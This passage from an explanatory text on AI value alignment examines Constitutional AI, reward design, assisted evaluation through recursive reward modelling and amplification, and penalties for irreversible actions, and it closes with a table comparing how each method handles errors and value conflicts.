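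Greater agreement among interpreters doesn't make their judgements better. Rewriting "minimise harm" as "minimise physical injury" would probably make interpreters more consistent, but it would also stop humiliation from counting as a harm. Whoever edits a rule for clarity can therefore change its moral content.

Under Constitutional AI, whose values count therefore depends on who writes and revises the principles. In the original version, the developers did this. In a later experiment, about 1,000 American adults proposed more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. The resulting public constitution kept statements that reached a threshold of agreement within opinion groups that the organisers had identified. Some proposals conflicted. One said AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another said it should not be trained on the principles of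 diversity, equity and inclusion. The experiment gave more people a say, but the organisers still chose the participants, set the threshold and rewrote the chosen statements in the form that training required.

Scientific models can also replace a programmer's guesses. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, object to rewards such as −10 for a one-minute delay, because a programmer could as easily have written −50. They use established models instead. For a drone that delivers disaster aid, one reward multiplies predicted deaths, people affected and damage costs, so the drone favours routes through the worst-hit areas. They report that such rewards were more consistent and performed better than hand-set ones across simulated disaster, wildlife and medical tasks.

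The model can replace a poor guess about how many people a disaster will affect. But Rigley and colleagues assumed that the three quantities in the formula are equally important. Predicted damage costs rise with an area's gross domestic product, so the formula can favour a richer area over a poorer one with similar casualties. Someone who thinks aid should depend on suffering rather than property values would need a different formula, even if the predictions were more accurate.

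### Help with judging complex behaviour

Reddy and colleagues suggest combining ReQueST with recursive reward modelling or iterated amplification for tasks that a person can't judge unaided, such as running a public transport system. In recursive reward modelling, people train assistants on simpler tasks, then use those assistants to evaluate harder ones. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier parts, delegates those to copies of a model, and trains a stronger model on the combined answers.

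To help a user evaluate a new bus timetable, one assistant might calculate waiting times in each district and another might look for missed connections. The user could then judge a few clear summaries instead of thousands of journeys. Reddy and colleagues leave this for future work, so their experiments don't show how much it would improve the labels.

An assistant can also introduce a shared error. By Condorcet's theorem, the majority of 101 independent labellers can be right 98 per cent of the time even if each is right only 60 per cent of the time. If they all follow one assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time, each labeller becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 90 per cent of the time. Comparing their labels wouldn't reveal the assistant's mistakes.

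Even a perfect assistant leaves the moral question to the user. It can report that a timetable saves 10,000 commuters two minutes each and makes 100 hospital patients wait an extra half-hour, but the user still has to decide whether this is an improvement.

### Acting cautiously

When plausible rewards conflict, a system can avoid actions that it couldn't undo and ask for more information. Krasheninnikov and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulated kitchen, where an agent can turn flour into dough and then dough into either cake or toast. If one reward favours cake and the other toast, the agent should make the dough, which serves both, and then stop.

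To make the agent pause, they subtract a penalty from the value of each action:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) - \lambda \times \text{expected loss of future reward}$$

Here Q is the total reward the agent expects if it takes action a, and λ is the weight on caution. For each plausible reward, the loss is how much less the agent could obtain after the action than after doing nothing. Suppose Alice is equally likely to want cake or toast, the right dish is worth 1, and each step of delay reduces its value by 2 per cent. Making toast immediately has an expected reward of 0.5 and an expected loss of 0.49, because it uses up the dough. Waiting has an expected reward of 0.49 and no loss. The agent therefore waits only if λ is above about 0.02.

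In the experiments, Multitask Inverse Reward Design and one of its variants were best at stopping one reward from overwhelming the other, but their caution occasionally led the agent to do nothing instead of making dough. The right behaviour also depends on which rewards the developer considers plausible. In another test, one reward gave 3 for cake, the other gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta, which needs flour instead of dough. If Alice might want neither cake nor toast, the agent should save the flour for pasta. If she certainly wants one of them, it should make dough. The methods that behaved well under one assumption failed under the other.

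Asking again has limits too. If Alice hasn't decided between cake and toast, another question will only show that she is unsure. People also lose patience with a system that checks every decision, and an emergency may leave no time to ask.

In a moral dilemma, this kind of caution can favour one ethical view over another. Suppose the system assigns equal probability to diverting the trolley being worth 4 more than staying on course, as a consequentialist might judge, and 4 less, as a deontologist might. The two options have the same expected reward, but diverting has an expected loss of 2 compared with doing nothing, because it is 4 worse under the deontologist's reward. Staying on course is doing nothing, so its loss is zero by definition. With any positive λ, the system therefore lets the trolley hit the five people.

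The formula treats inaction as neutral, which a consequentialist would dispute. If the developer instead measured each loss against the best action under each reward, both actions would have an expected loss of 2 and the system would be indifferent. Using inaction as the default makes good sense in the kitchen example, but it decides a contested moral question in the track example.

### Which additions decide between values?

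The table compares the additions by what they can do about mistakes, disagreements and conflicts of values.

| Addition | Errors | Disagreement | What decides between conflicting values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated questions | Measure random slips | Reveal conflicts within one person | Nothing |
| Reflective dialogue | Reduces some, especially with few examples | Reveals different reasons and definitions | The person, perhaps influenced by the suggestions |
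| Demonstrations and other evidence | Reduce them if the sources have different weaknesses | Reveal gaps between words and actions | The weight given to each source |
| Written principles | Reduce inconsistent judgements | Reveal conflicts if the authors leave them visible | Whoever writes and interprets the principles |
| Assisted evaluation | Could reduce factual errors | Can hide it if everyone relies on one assistant | The person who evaluates the result |
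| Cautious action | Limits harm from a wrong reward | Draws attention to conflicts between plausible rewards | The default action, if nobody can answer in time |

A developer could use several of these methods on the same disagreement. Suppose two labellers give opposite answers to the trolley dilemma. Repeated questions might show that both are consistent, dialogue might show that one counts lives and the other refuses to redirect harm, and an assistant might confirm that they agree about who is on each track. The developer would then have good reason to stop treating either answer as an error, but would still need a rule for deciding which track the train should take.
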